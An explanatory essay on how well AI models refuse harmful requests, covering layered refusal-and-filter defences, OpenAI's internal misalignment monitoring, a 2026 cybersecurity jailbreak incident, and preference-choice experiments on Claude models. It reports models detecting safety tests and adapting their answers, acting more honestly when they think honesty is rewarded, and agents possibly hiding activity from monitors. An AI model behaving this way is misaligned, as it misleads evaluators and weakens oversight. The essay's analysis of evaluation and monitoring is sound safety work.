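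Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of attacks and a filter misses 5% of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks succeed. But their failures may not be independent, because a disguise that makes a request look harmless to the model may also get it past the filter. If every attack that got past the model also got past the filter, 2% would still succeed. A filter therefore helps most when it checks something the attacker has not disguised, such as the finished answer.

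Filters also block some harmless requests by mistake, and even a low error rate blocks many of them because most requests are harmless. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it will block about 100 harmless requests for every harmful request it receives. Developers can reduce these errors by filtering only certain subjects, which would fit the heavy blocking in biology, or by sending doubtful cases to a slower, more careful check.

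OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors the models it uses internally. Probes first read a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, further automated investigation and a human response. The company also considers how to monitor agents without encouraging them to hide what they are doing, a risk that also arises when a reward depends on a model's written reasoning.

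These arrangements imply that OpenAI uses trained refusals as one layer of protection but does not trust them to be enough on their own. Refusing 99.9% of harmful requests would be impressive in an experiment, but a model that did so would still fail 1,000 times in a million such requests. A developer can also usually update a filter faster than it can retrain a model.

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had addressed the problem, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later, so its good result applies to the repaired model. The newsletter also describes Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offers privately to trusted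 organisations, as the version of the model without safeguards. If that is right, much of the difference between the two can be removed without training a new model.

### When a model suspects a test

A test may also give a misleading result if the model recognises it. The Decoder reported OpenAI as saying that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, in an article listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page in December 2026. The experiments on reward-seeking showed how this could happen, since one late version of o3 was far more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

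Even a modest effect could distort a low failure rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model complies with 1% of attacks when it suspects a test and 5% when it does not. If it suspects a test 80% of the time during an evaluation, the measured rate is 1.8%. If it suspects a test only 10% of the time with real users, the rate in use is 4.6%, about two and a half times as high. An evaluation could also overstate the rate in use if a model complies more often when it suspects a test because it concludes that a harmful answer would do no damage.

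Covert testing, like the GAO's, stops a company from treating the testers differently, but the model may still recognise an artificial request from its wording. Realistic requests reduce this problem, as does data from ordinary use, which OpenAI included when it evaluated its training on beneficial traits. Neither is easy to obtain for biological weapons, because requests about them are rare in ordinary use and look suspicious whatever their wording.

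### Why product tests can't identify the training signal

The test results don't show whether OpenAI's training signals produce stronger refusals than Google's. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted attacks that worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the companies disclose little about their rewards, and their models also differ in pretraining data, size, the way they reason and the filters around them. Even successive models from one company differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training signals. Grok's improvement in biology, for example, could have come from a new reward, new training examples or a new filter.

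The gap between how models handle plain and disguised requests also doesn't show which training signal developers used. The same gap could appear whether they rewarded refusals, penalised harmful answers or did both.

A developer could learn more by training two copies of a model with different reward and penalty signals, keeping everything else the same, and running both through a test such as FAR.AI's before adding filters. Publishing only the attack success rates would give attackers little help.

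### Giving models a choice

Choice tests are a more direct way to look for a learned aversion than attack tests, because they measure what a model picks when it has alternatives rather than whether it can be made to comply. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic repeatedly asked it which of two tasks it would rather do. Its strongest preference was against harmful tasks, such as designing a deadly virus. It had a weaker preference for being free to write whatever it liked, and a slight one for easier tasks.

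Researchers can turn such choices into ratings. In a common method, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a model chooses task i over task j is

e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)),

where r_i and r_j are the tasks' ratings. If "do nothing" has a rating of 0, a task with a negative rating is one that the model usually avoids when it can do nothing instead. A task rated −3 would win against doing nothing about 5% of the time. The rating therefore measures how consistently the model avoids the task, which a single refusal can't show.

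Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) reports that Opus 4 showed a "robust and consistent aversion to harm" in its self-reports and its behaviour. When Anthropic let it end simulated conversations, it tended to end the harmful ones. It also showed what Anthropic calls apparent distress when real users sought harmful content. These behaviours appeared mainly when users persisted after several refusals. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end such conversations in its chat apps as a last resort, but instructed them not to use it if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

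Letting the model leave makes the test stronger, because leaving requires an action beyond writing a refusal. An agent that writes a refusal but still makes the harmful tool call would fail an equivalent test of its actions. However, Anthropic trained Claude to avoid harmful tasks, so finding that it does is partly a check that the training worked.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested whether Claude's preferences would hold when prices changed. They let three Claude models explore four virtual rooms of letters. One room had letters on subjects the model had said it liked, another had programming problems, a third had repetitive tasks, and the last had criticism of the model. The models first explored freely. In another condition, they received 200 coins and had to pay for each visit, 20 coins for the favourite subjects and 2 for the criticism.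 In a third condition, they earned coins for each visit instead, 2 for the favourite subjects and 20 for the criticism.

A model can name a favourite subject when asked without having any reason to pay more for it. Across 90 sessions, Tagliabue and Dung found that the models' stated preferences generally matched their choices, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others. In a separate experiment, they gave the models differently worded versions of a well-being questionnaire with the same meaning. The answers were generally inconsistent across versions, though they did not vary purely at random.

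The unpleasant room contained insults, not requests for help with an attack, so these results are weak evidence of how strongly a model avoids causing harm. The same design could test that by offering increasing rewards for a harmful task. Under the fixed-weight model described by Brennan and colleagues, a high enough reward would eventually lead an AI to comply. An AI that refused at every reward level would have something closer to a built-in prohibition, at least within the range tested.

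The answer format can also change how strong a model's aversion appears. One experimenter tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 12 options, including ten tasks from Anthropic's study and doing nothing. The models answered either freely or in a fixed format that made them pick one option. Each model liked and disliked the same tasks in both formats, but the strength of its preferences sometimes differed substantially. When answering freely, the models often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked. Haiku sometimes wrote that the options looked like a test, so its choices may partly reflect what it expected a tester to want.

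If a model still avoids harmful tasks when the question format changes, that is evidence of a learned aversion. But the strength of the preference changes between formats, so a rating from one may not predict how firmly the model will refuse in another. A model can also choose against a task when it is one of two options, but comply when a user builds up to it over a long conversation. Choice tests therefore complement attack tests but can't replace them.

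None of this shows whether a model feels anything. Tagliabue and Dung assume that the choices reflect the model's goals rather than a tendency to please people or safeguards its designers added. Refusal training is one of those safeguards, and it could produce the same choices whether or not the model experiences anything. Tagliabue and Dung are uncertain whether their methods measure welfare at all, and Anthropic says it is highly uncertain about Claude's moral status.
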